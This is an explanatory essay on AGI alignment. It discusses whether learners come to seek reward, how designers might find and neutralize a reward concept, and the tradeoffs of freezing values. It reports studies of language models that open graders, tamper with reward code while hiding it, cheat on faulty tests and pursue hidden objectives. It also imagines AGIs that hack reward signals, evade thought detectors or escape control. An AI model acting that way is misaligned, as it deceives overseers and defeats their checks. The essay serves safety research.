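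It would be a sign that an AGI already understands its own training if it searched for the program that scores it, or if it behaved differently when its beliefs about the scorer changed (a later section describes a test for this). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that versions of o3 looked for or opened the grader in up to a third of samples in some tests.

The absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the learner doesn't understand its training. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, a monitor of its internal activity found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A similar monitor might miss a young AGI's first crude idea of a scorer, because the AGI's concepts could look quite unfamiliar.

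Passive learning could teach an AGI how its own training works before it receives any reward. An AGI that learns from video will see trainers give treats to dogs and teachers mark exams, and one that learns from text may read about reinforcement learning. But Byrnes suggests that starting with passive learning may help keep the AGI from undermining the plan. This stage would also provide the concepts that early reward depends on, so the designers can't simply leave it out.

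Turner expects a passive learner to know little about itself, because nothing it does affects the data it has to predict. It could know that people train dogs with treats and still not know that anyone is training it. If so, there is time to give reward before the AGI understands its own training, until it starts to act and connects its own rewards with what it has seen. That might not take long, because it would already know what training with rewards is and would only have to notice that it is being trained that way.

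### Language models already know about reward

Turner argued in his 2022 essay that early in reinforcement learning, a system has not yet learned about reward, so thoughts about reward can't be reinforced at that stage. He no longer endorses this argument for language models, because they are trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before they undergo any, and may be thinking about reward from the first step. He has since said that he didn't fully take this in when he wrote the essay.

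He now considers it more likely that a model will come to pursue reward. Models know the concept of reward, and they may also have learned the idea that smart AIs always pursue it, and may act accordingly. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that reliably prefers reward to doing its task. He distinguishes this preference from the cheating models often do, such as writing code that returns the expected answers to a test. A model that cheats has found an unintended solution, and it may not value the reward signal at all.

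Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that invited cheating, from flattering users about their politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in far fewer than 1% of 33,000 trials. Turner puts the count at 8, but the paper reports 45, including 7 in which the model also tried to avoid detection.

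The result supports Turner's view, because the training had encouraged cheating and the model still hardly ever tampered with its reward. But the model was much weaker than today's, and the idea of editing the code may seldom have come up. Turner also acknowledges that tampering is only one way to pursue reward. A model could do its work well purely because good work gets high scores, and this experiment wouldn't detect that.

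Newer models think about their graders a lot. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its answers accordingly. Researchers found internal activity in Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, that distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, and this distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. Thoughts about the grader had evidently helped it earn reward, so training would strengthen them.

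These models never had the ignorant early stage that the schedule calls for. The closest comparison is a model that learns good behavior first and then gets more training to make it capable. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, and the models again began to reason more about reward. They haven't studied this in depth, but it suggests that good early training doesn't keep reasoning about reward from becoming more common later.

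However, a model can think about reward without wanting it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider reasoning about reward useful for many purposes and not harmful in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a skeptical response to their work, quotes their finding that successful cheating remained very rare during the part of o3's training they studied.

### Removing texts about AI

Designers could try to delay the learner's understanding of its own training by removing texts about AI from what it reads. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a broad version of this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their filter removed general discussion of AI, along with hostile passages about intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the main training data, which the researchers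 replaced by repeating other documents.

The models then answered questions with two possible answers, one of which was misaligned but would help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. On one set of questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, they chose it 40% and 22% of the time. Filtering only slightly reduced the model's ability. After further training on conversations and preferences, the average score on seven standard tests was 0.48 with the filter and 0.49 without it.

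Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues kept the discussion of AI in the data and added millions of synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. These documents made up about 1% of the data and cut the misaligned answers on the first set from 45% to 9%. The average ability score fell slightly more, to between 0.45 and 0.47 depending on when the researchers added the documents.

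This is a problem for early reward, because the more effective method gives the learner more to read about AI. But the designers could do both in turn, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training. An AGI could get its early rewards first and then read about well-behaved AIs, along with the computer science it needs for its work, so filtering would only delay its education.

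The experiment doesn't show that filtering would keep a learner from thinking about reward. The filtered models kept some basic knowledge of AI, and none of them went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the kind of training during which o3 came to reason more about its graders. Choosing between two answers about an imagined AI is also weak evidence of a model's goals. And it would be very hard to remove every text from which a learner could get the idea of reward, since people also write about wages, exams and dog treats. In Turner's diamond story, an AI trained on censored data finds the missing information anyway, and may even read Turner's post.

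### From language models to a learner that starts from scratch

Byrnes doubts that findings about language models reveal much about brain-like AGI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* says that recent progress with language models doesn't remove the risks of brain-like AGI. In the discussion under *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he predicts that as systems rely more on reinforcement learning, ideas from language-model alignment will apply less and older arguments about goal-directed agents will apply more.

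This matters for early reward because a brain-like AGI, like a child, could get its first rewards before it can read. The argument that Turner gave up for language models would still hold for such a learner. He had been picturing a robot that people train with a reward button.

A reader in the same discussion thought that the type of algorithm might matter less, because a system's current behavior can help keep that behavior in place despite the tendencies of the underlying learning algorithm, in reinforcement learners as well as language models. Byrnes replied that an AI may behave well only because it is waiting for a chance to do something else. He also warned against assuming that what is true of systems trained mainly by prediction also applies to systems trained in other ways.

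Byrnes is probably right that a learner starts out not knowing about reward, since language models know about it only from reading. But reading alone can't explain why o3 thought about its graders more as its reinforcement learning went on. A brain-like AGI would go through reinforcement learning too, so something similar could happen once it had a concept of reward. We can't learn from language models how long it would take to form that concept. And if developers built a language model into a brain-like AGI, the AGI would know about reward from the beginning, so they couldn't reward it before it had the concept.

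## Finding the reward concept inside the learner and editing its value

Designers who can't keep an AGI from learning about its own reward could let it learn, find the resulting concept in the world-model, and make sure the AGI doesn't value it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests using transparency tools to find "the reward signal itself" and lock its desirability at neutral. He has also imagined disconnecting the concept from the value function altogether. He thinks good timing might weaken an AGI's desire for reward, but removing the desire completely would probably take a special technique like this one.

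The AGI could still explain what its reward signal is and predict what would raise it, but the thought of raising the signal wouldn't attract it.

### What the edit changes

Suppose that a thought is a list of numbers, h, recording how active each unit of the world-model is. The value function multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so V = w · h. (Byrnes uses a similar simplification.) If the concept of reward corresponds to a pattern of activity u, scaled to length 1, the designers can change the weights by

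w ← w − (w · u)u

After that, adding more of u to a thought doesn't change its score.

A single edit doesn't last while rewards keep coming. In the earlier overshadowing example, the button concept ended up with a value of 0.75 and the task concept with 0.25, because the button was three times as noticeable. If the designers set the button's value to 0 and continue training, the AGI expects a reward of 0.25 and gets 1. Three quarters of the 0.75 difference is added to the button's value, which rises to 0.56. After a second edit, it returns to 0.42, and it takes ten edits to keep it below 0.05.

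Locking the reward concept's value at 0 works much better. The task concept then gets all of the missing credit, and its value rises toward 1. If each reward closes a tenth of the gap, the gap is 0.09 after 20 rewards. So the lock also strengthens the desire for good work, provided no other concept receives any of the credit.

### Finding the concept and checking it

The operators control the machine that holds the reward signal, so they can record the signal and look for activity in the world-model that rises and falls with it. But that activity may not be a concept of reward, because the reward can change while the AGI isn't thinking about it. So the operators also need to look at moments when the AGI thinks about its reward without getting any, for instance while it reads its own training code.

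Developers would have to search for several concepts, because the AGI could represent approval, the button press, the reward signal and the feeling separately. It may also represent its own reward differently from the treats it has seen dogs get in videos.

Next, the operators would check whether a candidate affects the AGI's choices. In a closed test environment, they could let the AGI choose between improving a solar cell and repairing the wire from a dead button. If suppressing the candidate makes the AGI lose interest in the repair but not in the solar cell, the candidate probably drives the wish to repair the wire. If the AGI's choices don't change, the candidate only accompanies that wish.

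Then they edit the value and test again in situations they didn't use in the search, such as one with a keypad instead of the button. They would have to repeat the whole process as the AGI learns, because its concepts change and the pattern u may come to mean something else.

### A value function that designers can reach

Byrnes's architecture makes the edit easier to define. The world-model and the value function are separate data structures, so programmers can locate each in memory even if they can't interpret its contents. They can remove a concept's value without changing the concept. Byrnes considers this a huge difference from language models, which don't store beliefs and desires separately.

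Designers could also divide the value function. Suppose the AGI's reward has three parts, one for better solar cells, one for satisfying curiosity, and one for the operator's approval. The AGI can learn a separate predictor for each part, and simple, human-readable code can combine the predictions into a score. If the AGI likes the idea of rewiring the laboratory, the operators might see that 0.2 points of its appeal come from solar cells and 2.8 from approval, and ask why.

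Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of understanding the network. It works even if nobody knows what a plan is about. For example, an AGI may like a habit of thought because it helps with brainstorming, which helps it prove theorems, which helps it find bugs, and so on through ten more steps. The predictors can still show which drive lies at the end of the chain.

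The operators can also change how much each prediction counts, as the brains of the salt-craving rats did. If they set the weight on approval to zero, every plan that depended on approval loses that part of its appeal immediately. Byrnes compares this to a steering wheel, which is safe only if the car's wheels respond immediately. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays video games, by contrast, would change its behavior very gradually after its reward function changed.

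Byrnes would add predictors for safety, including one for whether a plan leaves the AGI's own learning process, code and motivation alone. He warns against simply adding up the scores, because an extremely high score on something else could make up for a terrible safety score. Setting a minimum score for each safety predictor would prevent this. He also tentatively suggests 30,000 further predictors, one for every word in the dictionary, that would only inform the programmers. He hopes these would increase the computation by about 1%, but says he doesn't know.

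The predictors cover only the questions that someone thought to build in, and their outputs can mislead. The solar-cell predictor learns from the solar-cell part of the reward, which comes from a meter. If tampering with the meter has raised that part before, a plan to tamper again will look to the operators like a plan to make better solar cells. Byrnes asks whether anyone could trust the predictors in a very powerful AGI, and concludes that this is essentially the same problem as getting its learned values right.

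Editing an AGI's desires has a weakness too, since the AGI may resist. So the operators can rely on editing the weights only while the AGI can't interfere with them or doesn't want to. They would also need to know which changes to make. Byrnes says he isn't sure how to use this steering wheel, since it is much harder to see where an AGI is heading than where a car is.

### Giving the AGI a chosen desire

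If programmers can set one concept's value to zero, they may be able to set another's high, as in Byrnes's proposal to make an AGI value "human flourishing". *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* compares this to a person hearing their greatest hero announce that the moon is awesome. The person might start collecting moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a flight there, and strongly oppose any plan to blow it up. Byrnes thinks the announcement changes the value of one concept, the moon, and that this value spreads to every plan that involves it. In the AGI, he might also set every other value to zero.

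To find the concept, programmers could show the AGI videos and record which units are active when somebody says "human flourishing". Those units might represent a person saying the words rather than the concept itself, so Byrnes would study when else they are active and what they connect to. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) calls this plan one of the two most promising its author has found, and describes both as relatively simple and obvious for the kinds of AGI they suit.

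Byrnes chose this concept over "I am being helpful" partly because of what he calls the first-person problem. A video can show somebody else being helpful, but the programmers need the AGI's concept of itself being helpful. To find that, they would have to observe the AGI while it is being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behavior whether it is sincere. "My reward" is also a first-person concept, but it is easier to find because the operators know when a reward arrives.

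An AGI that valued only human flourishing might neglect to charge its batteries. It could in principle work out each time that charging them helps people flourish, but a real planner needs shortcuts. Byrnes would therefore let the AGI's old values fade gradually while useful habits gain value from the flourishing they lead to. The AGI might come to care about those habits at the expense of flourishing, but he hopes it won't, because a means usually ends up with less value than the goal it serves.

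In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes notes that if interpretability tools can change an AGI's motivations, "we hardly need the reward button anymore". If nobody pressed the button, the AGI would never credit it for a reward. But the programmers would also lose a way to correct the AGI's desires after the edit. If they went back to rewarding the AGI, it could start to value the reward channel again.

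Byrnes expects that the AGI wouldn't trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge any plan to do so by its present values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't agree to be fooled by a circle of white paper on the ceiling. A reader commenting on Byrnes's plan answered that people fool themselves all the time. Some bodybuilders inject synthol to look muscular, and some people who value "peace and harmony" avoid every argument, which makes their conflicts harder to resolve. If someone's concept of the moon is the white circle they see overhead, a paper circle satisfies it, and they will resist being told otherwise. By the same reasoning, an AGI whose concept of a good solar cell is "a high reading on the meter" could pass every test for an interest in buttons and still tamper with the meter.

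In 2023, Byrnes called this the least bad plan he knew and said he had no idea whether it would lead to a good future. He was more critical in *My AGI safety research*. He really doesn't like how the plan conflicts with continuous learning, since a concept that seems clear when the programmers edit it may stop being coherent as the AGI learns more. It also unnerves him that the AGI would have motivations very different from those of any agent that has existed.

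### What researchers can find and change today

Nobody has neutralized a learner's desire for reward in this way, but researchers have carried out similar steps in language models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for three concepts related to cheating: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an automated evaluator will check the work. For each concept, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed in that concept and as little else as possible. They computed the average difference in the network's activity from 60 pairs, and it correctly classified all 20 remaining pairs for every concept. This test was easier than recognizing the concepts in an agent's own plans, which don't come in matched pairs.

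A harder test is to find an objective without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the supposed quirks of the programs that score models' answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Four teams then tried to identify the model's objective. The three that had access to its internals and training data succeeded, using interpretability tools, behavioral tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. So people can discover that a model pursues what its grader rewards, though the training data may not help much with a brain-like AGI that learns from its own experience.

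Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to a value function. They trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the model would answer a problem correctly. Less than 1% of the model's units were enough to predict this. Other units tracked the equivalent of a reward prediction error, rising sharply when the model made unexpected progress and falling sharply when it made a mistake.

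Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of the value units in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they switched off the same number of random units. In the one layer where they also tested the recall of facts, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test and fell by 3.0 on another. The severe damage was fairly specific to reasoning, so an engineer who deleted everything that looked related to reward might end up with an AGI that can't reason. Xu and colleagues consider these results preliminary, partly because some of the units may matter only because they are unusually active. The units also track how well the model is doing, which isn't the same as a concept of reward that the model could come to value.

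A more careful intervention did little damage. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave the model Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They took 24 transcripts of its work and compared its activity in passages where it cheated with passages where it declined to. This gave them a direction v for cheating. While the model reasoned, they measured how far its activity h went in that direction, p = v · h, and reduced it only when it passed a threshold τ:

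h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the faulty problems and solved 75% of the original ones. With this kind of cap, it cheated on at most 3% of the faulty problems and solved about as many of the original ones as before. Meek and colleagues got the best result by adding a direction that a computer found by trial and adjustment to every step of the reasoning. The model then never cheated and solved 82% of the original problems.

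The best-performing direction was also hard to interpret. When Meek and colleagues translated it into words, they got mostly numbers and odd fragments, whereas the cheating direction gave "trick" and "disguised". An edit can therefore produce the right behavior even if nobody has found the concept behind it, so it is important to retest in new situations. A written instruction not to cheat also worked, reducing cheating to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable over long tasks. They studied only one model, and cheating on a test is different from wanting reward.

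Other researchers intervene during training, which is closer to locking a value. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues removed chosen concepts from a network's activity while it trained, so it had to learn the task without them. They tested this on models that start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. Removing the relevant concepts cut these answers about tenfold, and the models learned the original task just as well.

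*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, does the reverse by adding activity for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, during training and stopping afterward. Because the trait is already present, training builds less of it into the network. This prevented much of the change in character that some training data caused, with little loss of general ability. The method resembles blocking, but it could backfire in the simple value function described above. If designers supplied the button's value from outside, the reward would no longer be a surprise, so neither the button nor the concept of good work would gain value.

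In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a network's training updates change direction much more when it is learning to cheat than when it isn't. They therefore restrict the updates to directions from a clean run, without looking for a concept inside the network. On mathematical problems, this delayed cheating rather than preventing it. The interpretability company Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in such methods, argues in *Intentional design* that developers should steer training while it is under way, instead of having to train a model, test it and guess what to change, as they do now.

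### Why an edit might not hold

The most basic problem is that an AGI may have several representations of the same thing. Finding one good representation may be enough to make an AGI want something, but the designers have to find all of them to stop it from wanting that thing. Suppose they lock the value of the button concept at 0, but the AGI also has a concept of the click that the button makes, which is just as noticeable and has no value yet. The click gets three quarters of the missing credit and ends with a value of 0.56, so the AGI now wants clicks instead of presses.

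A concept that forms after the edit causes less trouble if the AGI has already had time to learn. Once the task concept predicts nearly all of the reward, a new concept of the click can gain value only from the small prediction error that remains. But this protection fails if the operator sometimes rewards bad work. The locked button concept can't absorb the resulting prediction error, so the error keeps recurring, and any unlocked concept that accompanies the press gains value from it.

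The AGI could also describe the same plan to itself in different terms. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI's desires to be somewhat incoherent, so a plan may look good when the AGI thinks about it in one way and bad in another. After the edit, "press my own button" might score zero, while "make sure the laboratory's equipment stays in working order" still scores well and leads to the same button. Editing the value of reward also doesn't remove the AGI's practical reasons for controlling the button, such as protecting its other desires.

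The edit can also remove too much if the reward concept overlaps with other concepts. Suppose the AGI's values point exactly along its concept of good work, and the cosine between that concept and the reward concept is c. (A cosine of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that they are the same.) Removing the reward direction from the value function reduces the value of good work from 1 to 1 − c². With a cosine of 0.35 the loss is about 12%, but with 0.8 it is 64%. Some overlap is likely, because the AGI has often done good work just before a reward. Meek and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.35 between cheating and declining to cheat, apparently because the model does both when it is about to finish a task. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove what the two had in common. The resulting direction still affected more than cheating on tests. When they pushed the model the wrong way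 along it, the characters in its short stories told more lies.

If the designers erased the concept of reward from the AGI's world-model, the AGI couldn't think about its reward. It then couldn't warn its operators that a sensor had been rewarding it for nothing, or predict how further training would change it. This is a good reason to edit only the value function, where the design allows it.

The operators could also automate the work by connecting their detector to the reward function, so that the AGI is punished whenever it thinks about seizing the button. (A later section covers rewards that depend on thoughts.) Many safety researchers consider this a terrible idea for language models, because the training changes the same network that the detector reads. Besides making bad thoughts rarer, this makes them harder to detect. Meek and colleagues keep their detector out of training for this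 reason.

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes agrees about language models but argues that a brain-like AGI would avoid the most direct form of the problem. The detector reads the world-model, which learns by predicting what will happen. The reward changes only the value function, so no update directly trains the world-model to hide thoughts from the detector.

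Byrnes later added a correction. The AGI might already have two ways of planning a deception, one of which doesn't set off the detector. The training wouldn't have created the undetected way, but if the AGI ever happens to use it, it escapes punishment and learns to use it more often. Partly hidden plans that earn smaller punishments could also lead the AGI to undetected deception step by step. Byrnes still thinks the method is much less obviously doomed in a brain-like AGI than in a language model.

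Repeated editing could cause a slower version of the same trouble, even if the detector never affects the reward. If the operators keep searching with the same tool and removing what they find, the desires that remain will be the ones the tool can't detect. It would help to keep a second test that they never use to guide an edit.

### How far to rely on such tools

Byrnes is happy to use interpretability as one part of a plan, but *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives four objections to the view, which he has heard from a number of people, that it will solve the whole problem. People may never understand some of what an AGI knows, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. If one entry in the world-model takes careful study, nobody will get through millions of them. The AGI also keeps learning, so its operators would have to keep pausing it to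 look again. A more careless company could skip the pauses and get ahead.

The objections that a learner's concepts are obscure and numerous are weaker here than they are for understanding a whole mind, because the designers need to find only a handful of concepts and have an exact record of the reward signal to guide them. The search might not need much data either, since Meek and colleagues found a useful direction with only 24 transcripts. Researchers still haven't agreed on a method, though. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how they gave up hope of a single technique to do everything after some of the more ambitious ones generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

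Looking for the reward concept can be useful even if the edit fails. If the designers meant the AGI to be indifferent to its reward, but the concept keeps appearing in its plans to rewire the laboratory, they learn that something went wrong and can switch it off. By contrast, Byrnes sees little point in using interpretability to watch an AGI deliberately trained to want a button, because its makers already know that it will try to escape control.

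The objection about constant learning is the hardest to answer. An edit is most likely to succeed early, when the AGI has few representations of its reward and can't yet resist, but editing early also leaves the most time for new representations to form. Designers could preserve the edit by no longer updating the value function, but the world-model would keep changing, which could change the meaning of the concepts whose values they had set.

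## Freezing values after early training

The value function of a brain-like AGI keeps changing as long as rewards differ from its predictions. Once training has given the AGI good desires, designers could stop those changes while the world-model keeps learning. An accidental reward for tampering would then not change what the AGI wants. Nobody has done this to a brain-like AGI, so the evidence consists of arguments, proofs about idealized agents and a few small simulations.

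### Byrnes's Catch-22

*The technical alignment problem* describes a dilemma that Byrnes calls a Catch-22. Suppose the value function predicts reward perfectly. Hacking the reward signal would bring an enormous reward, so the value function gives that plan an enormous score and the AGI carries it out. Now suppose the value function doesn't predict reward perfectly. Then the AGI's desires don't match its reward function, and that mismatch is what Byrnes means by inner misalignment. (Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the reward function and what the designers intended.)

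Byrnes suggests judging each update by whether it brings the AGI's desires closer to the designers' intentions. He wants to prevent an update that makes "I will secretly hack into my own reward system" more attractive, even though it improves the value function's predictions and so, strictly speaking, increases inner alignment.

The value function starts out random and needs many updates before it is useful, so designers who freeze it must choose a stopping point between random desires and a perfect match with the reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls stopping too early "under-sculpting", which leaves an AGI that doesn't want what its designers hoped it would. He calls stopping too late "over-sculpting", which leads the AGI to exploit every error in the reward function, for example by kidnapping the families of the people who give it feedback.

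One reader objected that these terms suggest a happy medium, even though an AGI can have both problems at once. A solar-cell AGI might already love high meter readings and still not care whether its cells last, in which case no stopping time would be right.

### One accident at three learning rates

Suppose the solar-cell AGI values its task at 5 and the idea of overwriting its reward signal at 0. While testing some software, it accidentally overwrites the signal in memory and gets a reward 100 above what it expected. The value it assigns to overwriting the signal then rises by 100 times the learning rate.

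| Learning rate | Value of repeating the hack | What the AGI prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | The hack |
| 0.01 | 1 | The task |
| 0 | 0 | The task |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the AGI is safe after one accident but not after many. The value of the hack reaches 4.9 after five accidents and 5.9 after six, when the AGI starts doing it on purpose. The size of the reward also matters, because an accident that brings 1,000 points above expectation adds 10 even at the lower rate. A corrupted number in memory could be very large, so slow learning gives little protection unless the designers also limit the size of prediction errors. With a limit of 20, the same accident would add only 2 even at the higher rate.

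Slow learning also delays the lessons that designers want. If the AGI undervalues durable cells, halving that error takes 7 rewards at a learning rate of 0.1 and 69 at a rate of 0.01, and at a rate of zero the error never shrinks.

If an AGI with frozen values hacks its reward channel by accident, it still learns that the hack produces a huge reward, just as Byrnes knows what cocaine would do to him. But if the AGI already wanted high reward before the freeze, it now knows how to get it.

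### Ways to stop or slow the updates

Byrnes thinks that an AGI has to keep updating its world-model to get anything important done, but that it "seems less crazy" to turn off the updates to its desires, at least in some situations.

The crudest method is to set the learning rate for all desires to zero at a chosen moment. This requires a well-chosen moment and a value function separate from the world-model, as in Byrnes's design. Statisticians use a similar trick called early stopping, because a model often learns the real pattern in its data before it starts to fit the noise. Byrnes doubts that an AGI would likewise form the right desires before the wrong ones. He is pretty sure that it would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get visibly annoyed when they catch it. Its desires would then be wrong from the first update, so stopping early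 wouldn't help.

A complete freeze might also make the AGI less capable. The AGI could still work out each time that checking its instruments leads to better cells, but it could no longer form the habit of checking them. Byrnes thinks the loss depends on how much the AGI relies on foresight rather than habit, and he expects that a very powerful AGI could do without strong new desires.

Designers could instead lower the learning rate gradually. If it starts at 0.1 and halves after every 1,000 rewards, the accident adds 10 points at the start of training but only about 0.3 after 5,000 rewards. They would have to guard the reward channel most closely at the beginning, when an accident does the most damage. They would also need to find mistakes in the AGI's values early, while rewards can still correct them.

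Designers could instead freeze only certain concepts, which they must first find inside the AGI. For his plan to install a desire for human flourishing, Byrnes considers this more realistic than stopping every update. He would keep that desire from fading and any other from becoming comparably strong, while letting the AGI acquire useful habits. The limit has to apply to whole plans as well as single concepts, because a value function that adds up everything in a plan could still score many button presses higher than one good cell.

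Designers could also screen each update before it takes effect. Byrnes mentions that an AGI might build such a mechanism for itself, to pause, inspect and roll back changes to its desires. The operators could keep a list of plans to tamper with the reward channel, score each plan with the proposed new values, and reject any update that raises any plan's score. This would catch the 10-point gain in the example. The value function may change many times a second, so a program would have to do most of the checking. The list would also have to cover the different ways the AGI might describe tampering to itself. Updates that favor a kind of tampering missing from the list would still get through.

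Another possibility is to allow updates only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks the human brain does something like this with compassion. He hypothesizes that part of the brain learns to recognize thoughts about other people, but only while the senses detect that somebody is there. The rest of the time it keeps working with a learning rate of zero. That would help explain why most people who could gain by wronging an absent friend don't gradually learn to stop caring. A reader replied that plenty of people would behave terribly if they were sure of getting away with it. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only as proof that such a thing is possible.

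An AGI's designers might similarly allow updates only while they can confirm that the reward channel is intact. The accident with the overwritten number would then not change the AGI's values, provided that the check detected it and the AGI couldn't fake the result.

### What a freeze costs

Freezing an AGI's values early also preserves any mistakes in them. Byrnes expects an AGI that wrongly likes all red buttons to lose interest once some of them bring no reward, but a frozen AGI would keep liking them. Its desires would also depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps on the random numbers that set up its network. This makes them harder to predict than the desires of an AGI that maximizes its reward, though Byrnes considers this a minor problem.

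Continued learning is also a limited remedy. *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025) points out that an update made after the AGI acts comes too late to stop some plans, such as copying itself out of the laboratory or editing its reward function. Freezing the AGI's values therefore gives up the chance to correct a liking for red buttons, but it barely reduces the chance of recovering from a takeover.

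A second drawback is that an AGI may not value concepts it forms after the freeze for their own sake. This does little harm when it needs them only as means. A frozen AGI that discovers a new material can still use it, because its planner can predict that the material will lead to better cells. But some new discoveries ought to matter for their own sake. Suppose the AGI learned to avoid injuring people before the freeze, and later discovers that one of its solvents slightly dulls the judgment of everyone in the building. If its concept of this effect has little in common with its old concept of injury, the effect gets no weight in its plans. Byrnes worries that new concepts would start out neutral and leave an AGI callously indifferent to whatever they describe.

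Old concepts can cause problems too. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent has to rebuild part of its world-model on a new foundation, as when someone who wants to get into heaven stops believing in heaven. Byrnes's example is an AGI whose goal is to do what its operator wants. At first it thinks of the operator as a single rational agent, and the goal is clear. Later it learns that the operator has contradictory wishes, which change with the situation and come from a brain made of neurons. The AGI may still assign the goal a high value, but it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to.

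Freezing the value function fixes the numbers it assigns to concepts but not what those concepts mean, so it can't stop the AGI's values from changing when its concepts change. The designers also can't know when this will happen. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and decides that everything is conscious. After that, it no longer values human lives above the lives of rocks.

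People who face a strange new case can think about it from several angles and notice how they feel, because their innate reactions still work. An AGI with frozen values either lacks such reactions or can't learn from them. Byrnes isn't sure what it would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

He thinks people underestimate this problem because the concept of "human flourishing" seems to apply sensibly to any situation. The phrase is partly a synonym for "good", so a person who asks whether some bizarre future counts as flourishing is asking whether it seems good. The person judges that with their own moral sense, whereas an AGI would have only the pattern it had learned.

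A reader of Byrnes's essay answered that language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions drawn largely from human writing. Byrnes agrees that today's models are basically fine, but he attributes this mostly to their imitation of people, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to do. The same reader wondered whether the only general solution might be to freeze the AGI's concepts along with its values. That would keep the meaning of those values stable, but an AGI that couldn't revise its concepts would be a poor researcher.

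Some researchers hope to find a concept so precise that no discovery could make its meaning unclear. Byrnes knows of no such concept that a powerful AGI could safely pursue single-mindedly and that would also help protect the world from other AIs. "Diamond" is fairly precise, but in Turner's scenario, a robot that values diamonds takes over the world.

Researchers disagree about how bad a freeze would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an AGI that gradually goes astray or a future that is good but less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans toward the more severe outcomes, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this view.

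### Planning by the present reward function

A freeze stops rewards from changing what the AGI wants. Computer scientists have studied a related idea, in which the reward function may change but the agent judges all its plans by the one it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. An ordinary learner tries to maximize

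Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

which is the sum, over future times t, of the reward for the state of the world S_t according to the reward function's settings Θ_t at that time. An agent that plans by its present reward function, at time k, maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Tampering can change the later settings Θ_t but not the present ones, so it adds nothing to the second sum.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains two rocks and a diamond. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial settings mistakenly give +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip each setting itself by standing on it. An ordinary learner sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and the diamond, because this scores 3 and the original settings allow at most 2.

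An agent that plans by its present reward function has no reason to seek those extra points. Its behavior depends on whether it takes account of later changes to its own goal. If it foresees that meeting the user will change its goal to collecting diamonds, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, because its current goal is to collect rocks. If it plans as though its present goal will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its goal along the way and it gathers diamonds as intended.

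Everitt and colleagues analyzed both kinds of agent, assuming that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world and that it rewards states of the world rather than its own settings. Under these assumptions, an agent that ignores its later change of goal has no reason to influence the reward function. If the settings also reveal nothing useful about the world, an agent that foresees the change may want to influence the reward function, but only to preserve it. These assumptions can fail. For instance, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Designers also have to choose between protecting the reward function from accidents, which favors the agent with foresight, and keeping it easy for users to correct.

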